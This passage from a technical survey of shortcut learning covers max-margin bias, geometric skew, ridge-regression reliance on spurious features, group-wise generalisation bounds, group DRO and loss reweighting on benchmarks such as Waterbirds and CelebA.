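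Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 synthetic examples. The core feature is close to ±1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it predicts the label almost perfectly. The spurious feature has the same distribution multiplied by 5, and agrees with the label 90% of the time. These numbers imply that the variance is largest, at 25.9, along a direction nearly parallel to the spurious feature, and is 0.37 along the perpendicular direction, which is mostly core. Producing an output with a variance of 1 therefore takes a squared weight norm of about 0.04 along the first direction and 2.7 along the second, 70 times as much. Logistic regression on these data, with many noise features added, relied heavily on the spurious feature and did poorly on data without the correlation. Whitening the inputs first largely prevented this.

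### Why scale alone is not enough

The noise features in that experiment are essential. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts with a dataset that has none. The core feature equals the label y, the spurious feature is +B or −B, and all four combinations occur. Let c be the core feature's weight and s/B the spurious feature's weight, so that the spurious feature adds s to the margin of a majority example and subtracts s from that of a minority example. The margins are then c + s and c − s. For both to be at least 1, c must be at least 1 + |s|, so the norm is smallest when c = 1 and s = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the spurious feature, however large B is and however few minority examples there are.

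A classifier must offset any use of the shortcut on the minority examples. In this dataset only the core feature can do that, and once its weight is large enough, the shortcut has no further use. A max-margin classifier will rely on a large spurious feature only if it can also fit the minority examples with little increase in the weight norm.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, provide one by adding noise to the same four points. An input has d coordinates: the spurious attribute times B, the label itself, and d − 2 independent standard Gaussians. Their Theorem 1 concerns n training examples of which k are in the minority. It states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

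- n > N₀ and k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's output than the core feature does. On a new minority example the two pull in opposite directions, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt. Accuracy on that group is therefore at most 50%, although one coordinate of the input is the correct answer.

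The proof uses a single weight vector to memorise the whole minority. The weights on the noise are a small multiple γ of the sum of the k minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise vector is in the sum, so its margin rises by about γd. A majority example's margin changes by γ times a sum of k unrelated inner products with mean zero, which is typically only about γ√(kd). When d is large compared with k, the minority margins therefore rise while the majority margins barely change. The logarithm in the condition on d accounts for the worst case among the n examples.

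A rough calculation shows what determines the balance. Suppose the majority margins are exactly 1, so that c + s = 1. Minority examples then start from 1 − 2s and need a correction of 2s, which requires γ of about 2s/d and adds about 4s²k/d to the squared norm. The total is

(1 − s)² + s²/B² + 4s²k/d,

and it is smallest at

s = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d).

The shortcut contributes more than half of the margin when 1/B² + 4k/d is below 1. With B = 10, k = 100 and d = 10,000, its share s is about 0.95, and nearly every new minority example is misclassified. With B = 1, s is 0.49. So when memorisation adds little to the weight norm, the two features contribute about equally at B = 1, and the shortcut contributes more as its scale B increases. This estimate ignores the overlap between noise vectors, but it suggests that the theorem's condition on B is stricter than necessary.

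### Fewer parameters than examples

The total number of examples hardly matters here. Corollary 1 of the same paper sets d = τn for some τ between 0 and 1, so that the linear model has fewer parameters than training examples. Given a large enough B, the shortcut still outweighs the core feature if n > N₀ and

k < n·min(1/10, τ/(C₁ log 3n)).

Such a model could not fit arbitrary labels on all n examples, but it only has to memorise the minority. This qualifies the previous section's explanation from overparameterisation. It is also consistent with one detail of the experiments there, that the best reweighted model on Waterbirds had 90 random projections, fewer than the 240 minority images in the training set.

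Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. Training accuracy reached 100% and the training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy remained below 40% after 50,000 epochs. The model classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly and about 30% of new minority examples. They report the same dependence on the shortcut with an explicit weight penalty and in neural networks.

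They attribute this result to the max-margin bias, but the run is probably not a clean example of it. About 100 of the 1,000 examples belong to the minority, which is at the theorem's limit of n/10, and 300 dimensions are not many for memorising 100 examples. The formula above gives s ≈ 0.43, so the core feature should contribute slightly more than the shortcut, and minority accuracy should be above 50%. Overlap between the noise vectors increases the norm needed for memorising and should lower s further.

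The path of training is a more likely reason for the 30% than a preference for the smallest norm. After one small gradient step from zero, the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the output as the core feature, because its scale affects both the gradient and the output. Logistic regression approaches its limit only logarithmically, and Nagarajan and colleagues show that gradient descent can retain such an early dependence for a very long time, an effect they call statistical skew.

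### Geometric skew

Photographs have neither a coordinate that equals the label nor hundreds of independent Gaussian coordinates, so Nagarajan and colleagues looked for a property of real data that could play the same part. They found that the norm of a max-margin classifier grows with the size of the dataset. To measure this, they split MNIST into the digits 0–4 and 5–9, passed the images through a layer of random ReLU units wide enough to make the classes linearly separable, and fitted the classifier to subsets of different sizes. They found the same growth on CIFAR-10. They treat it as an empirical observation, and suspect that it occurs because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

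The minority is a small subset, so fitting it alone takes a smaller norm than fitting everything. This gap is the geometric skew. Let A be the smallest norm with which the core features give every training example a margin of at least 1. Let M be the smallest norm with which they do so for the minority alone, while keeping the majority examples on the correct side of the boundary. The argument then runs as follows:

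1. Put a weight of 1/B on the spurious feature, which takes the values ±B. Majority examples get a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1.
2. Add twice the classifier that fits the minority. Minority margins rise to at least 1, and majority margins do not fall.
3. The squared norm of the result is 1/B² + 4M², so the max-margin classifier's is no larger.
4. If the spurious feature contributes only s to a margin, where s is below 1, the core features must supply at least 1 − s on every example. That takes a norm of at least (1 − s)A.
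5. Combining the two gives s ≥ 1 − √(1/B² + 4M²)/A.

If B is large and M is a tenth of A, the spurious feature's contribution s is at least 0.8. Reversing the feature at test time then reduces the margin of a majority example by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify those that had a margin of 1. A further condition, that fitting the minority takes less than about half the norm of fitting the majority, ensures that s is positive. If the minority is the easier group to fit, s is at most A/M − 1, where M is now the norm for the minority with no condition on the majority. In the four-point dataset, A = M = 1, so the bound correctly gives s = 0.

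The inequality in step 5 contains B only as part of the product B·A, so a spurious feature of modest size still counts as "large scale" if classifying by the core features requires weights with a large norm. For example, classifying by shape may require many small, carefully balanced weights, while classifying by colour requires only one. This definition is more useful for networks than a comparison of raw variances, because training determines the scale at which a hidden layer represents a feature.

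To rule out simpler explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues restrict the theorem to tasks that should be easy. The core features determine the label completely and have the same distribution in training and test. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the core features given the label, and has its own coordinate. They built such a task by adding a two-valued feature to the random MNIST features. They varied how often this feature agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100%, and tested a max-margin classifier on data with the relation fully reversed. Test accuracy fell steadily as the agreement in training increased. A version with CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

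Further experiments trained ResNets on altered images. In one CIFAR-10 task, the images had an added line whose colour was correlated with the class in training but not in testing, and accuracy dropped by at least about 10%. In a cat-versus-dog task, most training images were tinted blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, and accuracy dropped by at least about 20% when all the test images were green. The tint was not correlated with the label, but a particular combination of the colour channels was. These failures are consistent with the geometric account, but training a ResNet for a finite time also produces statistical skew, so the drops alone do not establish the cause.

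The theorem also has a gap, as Puli and colleagues point out, because a positive weight on the spurious feature need not cause errors. They give an example where this weight is positive and test accuracy is 100%. The part of the classifier that fits the minority may have learned something general, in which case it will outweigh the spurious feature on new examples too. Or it may have memorised the minority and be useless on new examples. The norm M does not distinguish these cases.

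### Regression and the covariance matrix

With a squared loss, one can calculate a model's reliance on a spurious feature almost exactly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². Each input has d core and d spurious coordinates with a joint Gaussian distribution, and the label is a linear function of the core coordinates plus noise. To measure reliance, they replace the core part of an example with that of an unrelated example, which is like replacing a boat with a truck in a photo but keeping the sea. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output on this hybrid and the original label. It is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

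Their Theorem 1 states that for large n and d of similar order, C is close to

θᵀ Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σθ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, θ contains the true coefficients (zero on every spurious coordinate), I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty τ solves 1 − λ/τ = tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)/n. It is larger than λ and falls towards it as the amount of data grows.

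Along each direction u_k used earlier, the matrix (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ multiplies the true coefficient by λ_k/(λ_k + τ), so high-variance directions keep most of their coefficient and low-variance directions lose most of it. The true coefficients are zero on the spurious coordinates only because contributions from several directions cancel there. When those contributions shrink by different amounts, they no longer cancel, and the spurious feature receives some weight.

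Two features are enough to see it. Let the core feature equal the label, let the spurious feature be B times an attribute that agrees with it 90% of the time, and set τ = 1. The formula for the shrunken coefficients then gives these contributions to the output on a majority example:

| Scale B of the spurious feature | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
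| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

At B = 5 the model misclassifies every minority example, even with unlimited data and a core feature that is never wrong. This happens only when the penalty is strong. With τ = 0.1 and the same B, the core feature contributes 0.78 and the spurious feature 0.17, so the model classifies minority examples correctly.

Bombari and Mondelli also derive an upper bound on C that is proportional to τ(L − m)/m. Here L is the largest variance of the spurious part in any direction, and m is its smallest variance in any direction once the core part is known. The bound grows with L and shrinks as m grows. A small m means that the core part nearly determines the spurious part, as when almost every boat is on blue water. Multiplying a single spurious feature by B multiplies L and m by the same factor, which leaves the bound unchanged, so the effect of pure scale in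 the table comes from the exact formula.

Without a penalty, and with more examples than the 2d coordinates, the squared loss has a single minimiser and the expected value of C is zero. Logistic regression, by contrast, fails in the result of Puli and colleagues even with fewer parameters than examples, because many directions can separate two classes and which one is learned depends on the norm. The squared loss also penalises margins above the target, as do losses designed for uniform margins. In practice, however, people tune λ. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance and enough data, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. The shortcut helps here because the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

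An overparameterised model with many more random nonlinear features than training examples provably matches the predictions of ridge regression with a positive λ, even when its actual penalty is zero. The nonlinear part of the features adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products between training examples, just as a private noise direction for each example would. It therefore makes memorisation possible in the sense of the previous section. The size of the effect depends on the activation function. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the equivalent λ was about 0.05 for tanh, and C was clearly positive without any penalty. For an almost linear activation, the equivalent λ was about 0.005 and C was near zero. A two-layer ReLU network trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 also relied on the spurious part when the penalty was close to zero.

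### Which feature has the large variance?

These derivations do not imply that the spurious feature is the larger one. If the core feature had the larger variance, the same preference would protect the minority groups. Whether scale explains a given failure therefore has to be tested on the data and the network's features.

The case is fairly good for image backgrounds. Background pixels tend to vary together, so a few directions account for much of their variance. Bombari and Mondelli tested whether this matters on the boats and trucks of CIFAR-10 by partly whitening the background before fitting a regression. The more evenly they spread the background's variance over directions, the less the model relied on the background. They held the total variance fixed, which shows that its concentration in a few directions matters, not only its overall size.

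Holstege and colleagues examined the last-layer features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and of BERT on MultiNLI. They measured each classifier's Rayleigh quotient, the variance of its output divided by the squared norm of its weights, which is high when the weights lie along high-variance directions. On all three datasets, the variances were very unequal and the ordinary classifier lay along the highest-variance directions. This alone is weak evidence, because fine-tuning trains the features to predict the label, so those directions may represent the bird as much as the background. Stronger evidence is that whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy on both image datasets.

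On MultiNLI, whitening hardly changed worst-group accuracy, even though the whitened classifier had a much lower Rayleigh quotient than the ordinary one and so did use directions with less variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to recognise entailment. The frequency of negation words fits the first suggestion. They occur in about 7% of the training pairs, and a yes-or-no feature with that frequency has a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the background in Waterbirds, where 26% of the images show water. This comparison is only suggestive, because BERT can represent a rare word by a large change in its features.

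Scale thus seems a poor explanation for the errors on MultiNLI. Using a better pretrained model made more difference than whitening. Holstege and colleagues found a much higher worst-group accuracy when they replaced BERT with DeBERTa-v3-base.

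## Generalisation bounds for small groups

The arguments so far predict which classifier training will select. A generalisation bound takes the trained classifier as given and puts an upper limit on its test error. The bound is looser for smaller training sets, and one can apply it to a single group. Researchers have used such bounds to justify giving rare classes larger margins and to adjust the losses of small groups.

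### From coin tosses to norms

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take the n training inputs and give each one a label ε_i of +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with these labels, and average that agreement over all possible tosses:

R = (1/n)·E[max over f of Σ ε_i f(x_i)].

Since nothing about an input predicts the coin toss, any agreement comes from the flexibility of the class. For linear classifiers whose weights have norm at most Λ, on inputs of length at most B, one can work it out in three steps:

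1. The sum Σ ε_i (w·x_i) is the inner product of w with the vector Σ ε_i x_i. It is largest when w points along that vector, where it equals Λ·‖Σ ε_i x_i‖.
2. The tosses are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared length of the vector is Σ‖x_i‖², which is at most nB².
3. R is therefore at most ΛB/√n.

The number of weights does not appear, only their norm.

The margin enters through the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or below, 0 for margins of γ or more, and a straight line in between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, and its slope is 1/γ, so it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. A standard theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

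test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This bound holds for every classifier in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it also holds for the one that training produces. Doubling the weights doubles both Λ and the margins and leaves the middle term unchanged.

### Deep networks

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended this kind of bound to ReLU networks of any depth d. Their proof adds one layer at a time, and each new layer contributes its norm and a factor of 2. With Euclidean norms, the complexity is at most 2^(d−1) times the product of the layers' norms, times the complexity of linear classifiers with norm 1. This bound does not depend on the network's width, so it holds even for infinitely wide layers.

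In terms of the overall norm ‖θ‖, the factor is (2‖θ‖/√d)^d. Once divided by γ, it depends on the weights only through ‖θ‖^d/γ, which is the inverse of the normalised margin for a network without bias terms. The implicit bias of gradient descent towards a large normalised margin therefore also favours networks for which this bound is small.

Limiting the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights separately does not limit the capacity of a network with three or more layers and unlimited width, which can still fit any labels on any number of points. Neyshabur and colleagues also prove that, if one limits only the overall norm, the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth.

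Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a different norm for most of the work. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, their spectral complexity is

S = (Π s_i)·(Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where s_i is the spectral norm of layer i and b_i adds up the lengths of its units' incoming weight vectors. (One can also measure b_i from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for a ResNet.) The product of the s_i limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Up to logarithmic factors, the capacity term of the bound is B·S/(γ√n).

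AlexNet, an early image network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller with random labels. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing it by the margins removed the growth. The overall Euclidean norm did not track the gap in this way. A network can fit random labels only by memorising, so the experiment is some evidence that memorisation lowers the normalised margins of real networks.

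### The bound for one group

The theorem requires only that the training examples be independent draws from the distribution on which one measures the error. The training examples of one group are independent draws from that group's distribution, so the theorem applies to each group separately. For a group g with n_g examples and a margin γ_g,

error on g ≤ (share of g's training examples with margin below γ_g) + O(C/(γ_g√n_g)) + a smaller term.

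The norm complexity C is ΛB for a linear classifier and B·S for the spectral bound. All groups share one network and therefore the same C, so their capacity terms differ only through γ_g and n_g. If every group of Waterbirds had the same margin, the term for the 56 waterbirds on land would be √(3,498/56), or 7.9, times the term for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

### The quarter-power rule

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, proved a bound of this form for classes, and used it to decide how a classifier should divide its margins between a frequent class and a rare one. With two classes, adding a constant to the output raises every margin in one class and lowers every margin in the other by the same amount. It does not touch the other weights, so C stays the same. The sum γ₁ + γ₂ is then fixed, and the quantity to minimise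 is

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂).

Shifting margin from one class to the other stops helping when 1/(γ₁²√n₁) = 1/(γ₂²√n₂). Solving for the ratio gives γ₁/γ₂ = (n₂/n₁)^(1/4), so each margin should be proportional to n^(−1/4). Cao and colleagues use the same formula for more than two classes but do not prove that it is optimal in that case.

If one applies the rule to the groups of Waterbirds, with the largest group as the unit, the numbers are:

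| Group | Training images | Capacity term at equal margins | Margin under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.9 | 2.8 |

For the largest and smallest groups alone, the rule makes the smaller group's margin 2.8 times the larger group's, but this lowers the sum of their capacity terms by only 18% compared with equal margins. The smaller group's term is still 2.8 times the larger group's, because the rule minimises an average over classes. Minimising the bound for the worst group would require equal capacity terms, which means margins proportional to n^(−1/2) and a margin ratio of 7.9.

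The exponent also depends on the type of bound. Cao and colleagues note that a bound that shrinks faster with n may hold for some networks, and that the best exponent would then be −1/3. This exponent follows from a capacity term of the form 1/(γ²n) and gives a ratio of 4.0 on Waterbirds. The theory therefore supports larger margins for smaller groups, but not the specific ratio of 2.8.

Experiments on classes support giving smaller classes larger margins. Cao and colleagues compared size-dependent margins with a single tuned margin for all classes, using the same training schedule for both. On eight imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the size-dependent margins reduced the error by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. This comparison does not test whether the exponent should be −1/4.

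The rule is harder to apply to groups than to classes because two groups can share a label. Landbirds on land and landbirds on water do, so adding a constant to the output moves both groups' margins in the same direction. To increase one margin while decreasing the other, the classifier has to change how it uses the background. In the four-point dataset of the previous section, the majority margin is c + s and the minority margin is c − s, where c and s are the contributions of the core and spurious features. Their sum is again fixed, at 2c. For the minority margin to be 2.1 times the majority margin, s must be −0.35c, which means the classifier counts water as evidence for a landbird. This causes no errors without noise, but if the core feature were noisy, it would reduce accuracy on the majority groups.

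### Group DRO and its size adjustment

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest of the groups' average losses. In the 2019 version by Sagawa and colleagues, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss.

Group DRO controls the training loss of the worst group, which is already near zero in a network that fits all its training data. With ordinary regularisation, ERM and group DRO both reached a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, and they differed by less than a percentage point on MultiNLI. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, reaching 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM. Strong L2 penalties made group DRO more effective on both image datasets, but the gap between training and test accuracy still varied between groups. On Waterbirds, the gap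 was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its loss, taking the dependence on group size from bounds such as the one by Cao and colleagues:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of [average training loss on g + C/√n_g].

C is now a constant, chosen on validation data, that replaces both the norm complexity and the margin. The added terms change which group counts as the worst when training minimises the maximum group loss. They would have no effect under ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change which parameters minimise it. On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore prioritises the smaller group over the larger one until the smaller group's training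 loss is 0.23 lower.

With strong penalties in both cases, the adjustment changed test accuracy (in per cent) as follows:

| Dataset | Worst group, unadjusted | Worst group, adjusted | Average, unadjusted | Average, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 86.7 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 93.4 |

The gain was large on Waterbirds, where the gaps differed most between groups, and small on CelebA, where they differed less. At C = 4 the Waterbirds model overcorrected, so the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. The observed gaps of 15.4 and 1.0 points differ by more than the factor of 7.9 that group size alone would give. Smaller margins in the smallest group are one of many possible explanations for the rest of the difference.

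Group DRO resembles giving minority groups a larger fixed weight in the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some choice of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, and they give a counterexample for non-convex losses. In their experiments, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% when they sampled all groups equally often. Idrissi and colleagues later compared the two methods and found a large advantage for group DRO only on MultiNLI.

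### Bounds that depend on the features

Accuracy can differ widely between groups even when they are the same size. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark with balanced training data, a ResNet-50 classified 100% of test images correctly in its best class and 16% in its worst. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for this case in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* and use it to develop a training method called MR².

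Their bound uses the features that the network feeds to its last layer. Let r_k² be the mean squared length of these features in class k, which is the squared length of the class mean plus the variance around it. For K classes of equal size, N training examples and last-layer weight vectors of length at most Λ, the capacity term is

(4√2·ΛK/√N)·√(Σ r_k²/γ_k²).

If the average margin is fixed, this is smallest when r_k²/γ_k³ is the same for every class, which makes γ_k proportional to r_k^(2/3). Zhu and colleagues observed that features vary more within harder classes, and the rule is meant to give those classes larger margins, though it depends on the length of the features as well as their spread. MR² also penalises examples of the same class whose features lie far apart.

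They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, and sorted the classes by accuracy. In the hardest third, accuracy was 56.7% with ERM, 56.5% with a uniform margin, 60.4% with the class-dependent margins alone and 61.9% with the full method. Accuracy in the easiest third also rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.9% with the full method. The method of Cao and colleagues reached only 57.0% in the hardest third, which is expected because its margins are all equal when the classes have equal sizes.

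Extending this to groups takes three changes. The feature lengths must be computed per group, which requires group labels for the training data. The bound must allow for unequal sizes. And it must target an error that counts all groups equally, where the original targets the error on data distributed like the training set. One can make the last two changes by repeating the coin-toss calculation with each example's loss divided by its group's size. The capacity term is then proportional to

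√(Σ r_g²/(n_g·γ_g²)),

and the best margins are proportional to (r_g²/n_g)^(1/3). If all groups had features of the same length, the smallest Waterbirds group would need 4.0 times the margin of the largest. The exponent differs from −1/4 because this version puts all groups into one bound, whereas Cao and colleagues add up a separate bound for each class.

The capacity term of Zhu and colleagues covers only the choice of last-layer weights on given features, so it does not account for a network that learned those features from the same examples. The class-dependent margins raised accuracy in the hardest third of ImageNet from 50.7% to 52.7% with frozen features from a pretrained ResNet-50, a setting closer to what the bound covers. It is also unclear whether minority groups have longer or more scattered features, as hard classes do. If they do not, the feature lengths would add little to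 the effect of group size.

### Bounds and shortcuts

A group bound contains the group's margins, its size and a norm, but no term for which features the classifier uses. It can therefore be smaller for a classifier that does worse on the group. In the worked example from the memorisation argument, which has 1,000 training examples with 50 in the minority, the minimum-norm classifier misclassifies about 82% of new minority examples, and the classifier that uses only the core feature misclassifies 16%. Both give every training example a margin of at least 1, and their norms are about 3.8 and 6.9 respectively. A typical input has a length of about 3.6, so the term 2ΛB/(γ√n_g) for the minority is about 3.9 for the minimum-norm classifier and 7.0 for the core-feature classifier.

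Neither bound is false, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. They are vacuous, meaning that they rule nothing out.

A bound well below 1 would be useful. For example, a bound of 0.1 for the waterbirds on land would mean that the network misclassifies few of them, whatever features it uses. Memorisation cannot produce such a bound. Suppose a classifier fits all n_g examples of a group by memorising them through separate noise directions of squared length σ². Raising each margin from zero or below to γ adds at least γ²/σ² to the squared norm, so the norm is at least γ√n_g/σ. The inputs have length at least σ, so the ratio ΛB/(γ√n_g) is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

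The same calculation shows a weakness in the argument for larger minority margins. Cao and colleagues hold C fixed while the margins shift, which is correct when the shift comes from a constant added to the output. But a network can also raise a minority margin by memorising those examples more strongly. If a group is fully memorised, the network can triple its margins by tripling the memorised part of the weights, which changes neither the ratio of the norm of that part to the margin nor the predictions on new examples.

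Statisticians met a similar problem in boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one. In 1999, Leo Breiman found that a boosting algorithm could produce larger margins than AdaBoost, the standard method, and still have a higher test error, a result that became known as Breiman's dilemma. Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that Breiman's algorithm had also built deeper decision trees, so complexity had risen along with the margins. This explanation reconciles Breiman's result with the theory, but it also means that a larger margin is not evidence of better generalisation unless one knows how the complexity changed.

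### How norm bounds behave in practice

The available norms for deep networks often grow with the training set even as the test error falls, so measuring them is not enough to give a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a five-layer network on MNIST subsets of different sizes m, each time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related one grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the error would fall by a factor of about 2.7 while the bounds would rise by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds still grew with m when a larger margin γ was chosen.

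This growth resembles the one behind geometric skew, which makes it cheap, in terms of the norm, to fit a small minority separately.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in some settings, no refinement of the norm would help. They constructed overparameterised models for which gradient descent finds classifiers with a test error of at most ε. Even when applied only to these classifiers, uniform convergence cannot guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than 1 − ε. Informally, the learned decision boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training set. These hardly affect the test error, but they make any bound that has to hold for all the learned classifiers at once nearly vacuous.

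*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability concerns whole learning problems, so uniform convergence can still fail for a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. The limits that Nagarajan and Kolter report in their own work offer a better defence of uniform convergence. Their main experiment used a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Their proofs also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This possibility matters here because Sagawa and colleagues tested their size adjustment on networks trained with strong L2 penalties.

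Larger surveys of trained networks have had mixed results. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, and reported surprising failures as well as some promising measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures derived from that study predict the direction in which generalisation changes, across many experimental settings. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. These complete failures can be rare, since some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. *Position* (2025) also describes many generalisation measures for deep learning as fragile.

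Almost all of this evidence compares one network with another, whereas the rules for small groups compare groups within a single network. The norm complexity is the same for every group in that network, so it cancels from the ratio. A norm that grows with the size of the training set therefore does not directly refute the claim that a group of 56 examples needs a larger margin than a group of 3,498. But it removes the main reason to trust that claim before testing it, because comparing two upper bounds is informative only if both are reasonably close to the true errors. The quarter-power margins and the C/√n_g adjustment are better regarded as heuristics with one tuned constant, and should be judged by the accuracy they produce.

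## Loss functions that set group margins

A target margin for each group is only useful if training can produce it. Reweighting the loss by group size, the obvious way to favour a small group, loses its effect as training goes on if the model can separate the data. On Waterbirds, this reweighting would give a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

### Why reweighting wears off

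At a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by ω gives

ω·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω)),

so the multiplier acts like a fixed deduction of ln ω from the margin. For ω = 62 the deduction is 4.1. That is a lot while margins are around 1, but training on separable data keeps raising the margins, and next to a margin of 400 a deduction of 4.1 is negligible. In the limit, a linear classifier reaches the same max-margin direction whatever the multipliers.

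Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they found no clear relation between the weighting and that number. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The comparison is rough because the first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

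The effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. BERT models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases with the most extreme weights needed over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this fading formally, in terms of implicit bias and margins, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

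Early stopping is therefore one exception, since it ends training while the deduction still matters. An L2 penalty is another, since it keeps the weights, and so the margins, finite. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the effect of reweighting. They point out that the strength of the reweighting then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a principled way to choose one given the other. Dropout, which does not penalise large weights, did not restore any of the effect. Batch normalisation preserved some of it in a ResNet, for reasons they could not identify.

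The last exception is a loss with a different tail. Suppose the loss falls like 1/m^K at large margins instead of exponentially. Then

ω/m^K = 1/(ω^(−1/K)·m)^K,

and the multiplier rescales the margin, which does not fade as margins grow. Puli and colleagues note that losses with such polynomial tails do not converge to the max-margin classifier. They leave open whether these losses also lead to shortcuts.

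### The vector-scaling loss

The polynomial case suggests a remedy for the logistic loss, which is to multiply the margin directly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine this with two older adjustments in the vector-scaling loss. For an example in group g with label y and output f, it is

ω_g · log(1 + e^(ι_g) · e^(−Δ_g·y·f)).

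Here ω_g is the usual multiplier, ι_g shifts the output, and Δ_g > 0 rescales it. The loss that Cao and colleagues based on their quarter-power rule uses only a shift.

At a large margin m, the vector-scaling loss is close to

exp(−(Δ_g·m − ι_g − ln ω_g)).

Both ι_g and ln ω_g are constants, so the growing margins eventually dwarf them. The factor Δ_g keeps its effect. The examples with the smallest Δ_g·m come to dominate the loss, and training raises that smallest value as far as the norm allows. By the rescaling argument used for ordinary margins, this amounts to finding the smallest weights for which

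m ≥ 1/Δ_g on every example of group g.

Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on separable data. They minimise the loss over all weights with norm at most R and show that, as R grows, the direction of the minimiser converges to that of this smallest-norm classifier. To give a minority group a larger margin, one has to give it a smaller Δ. (Strictly, 1/Δ_g is a floor, and a group whose examples are all easy can end up above it.)

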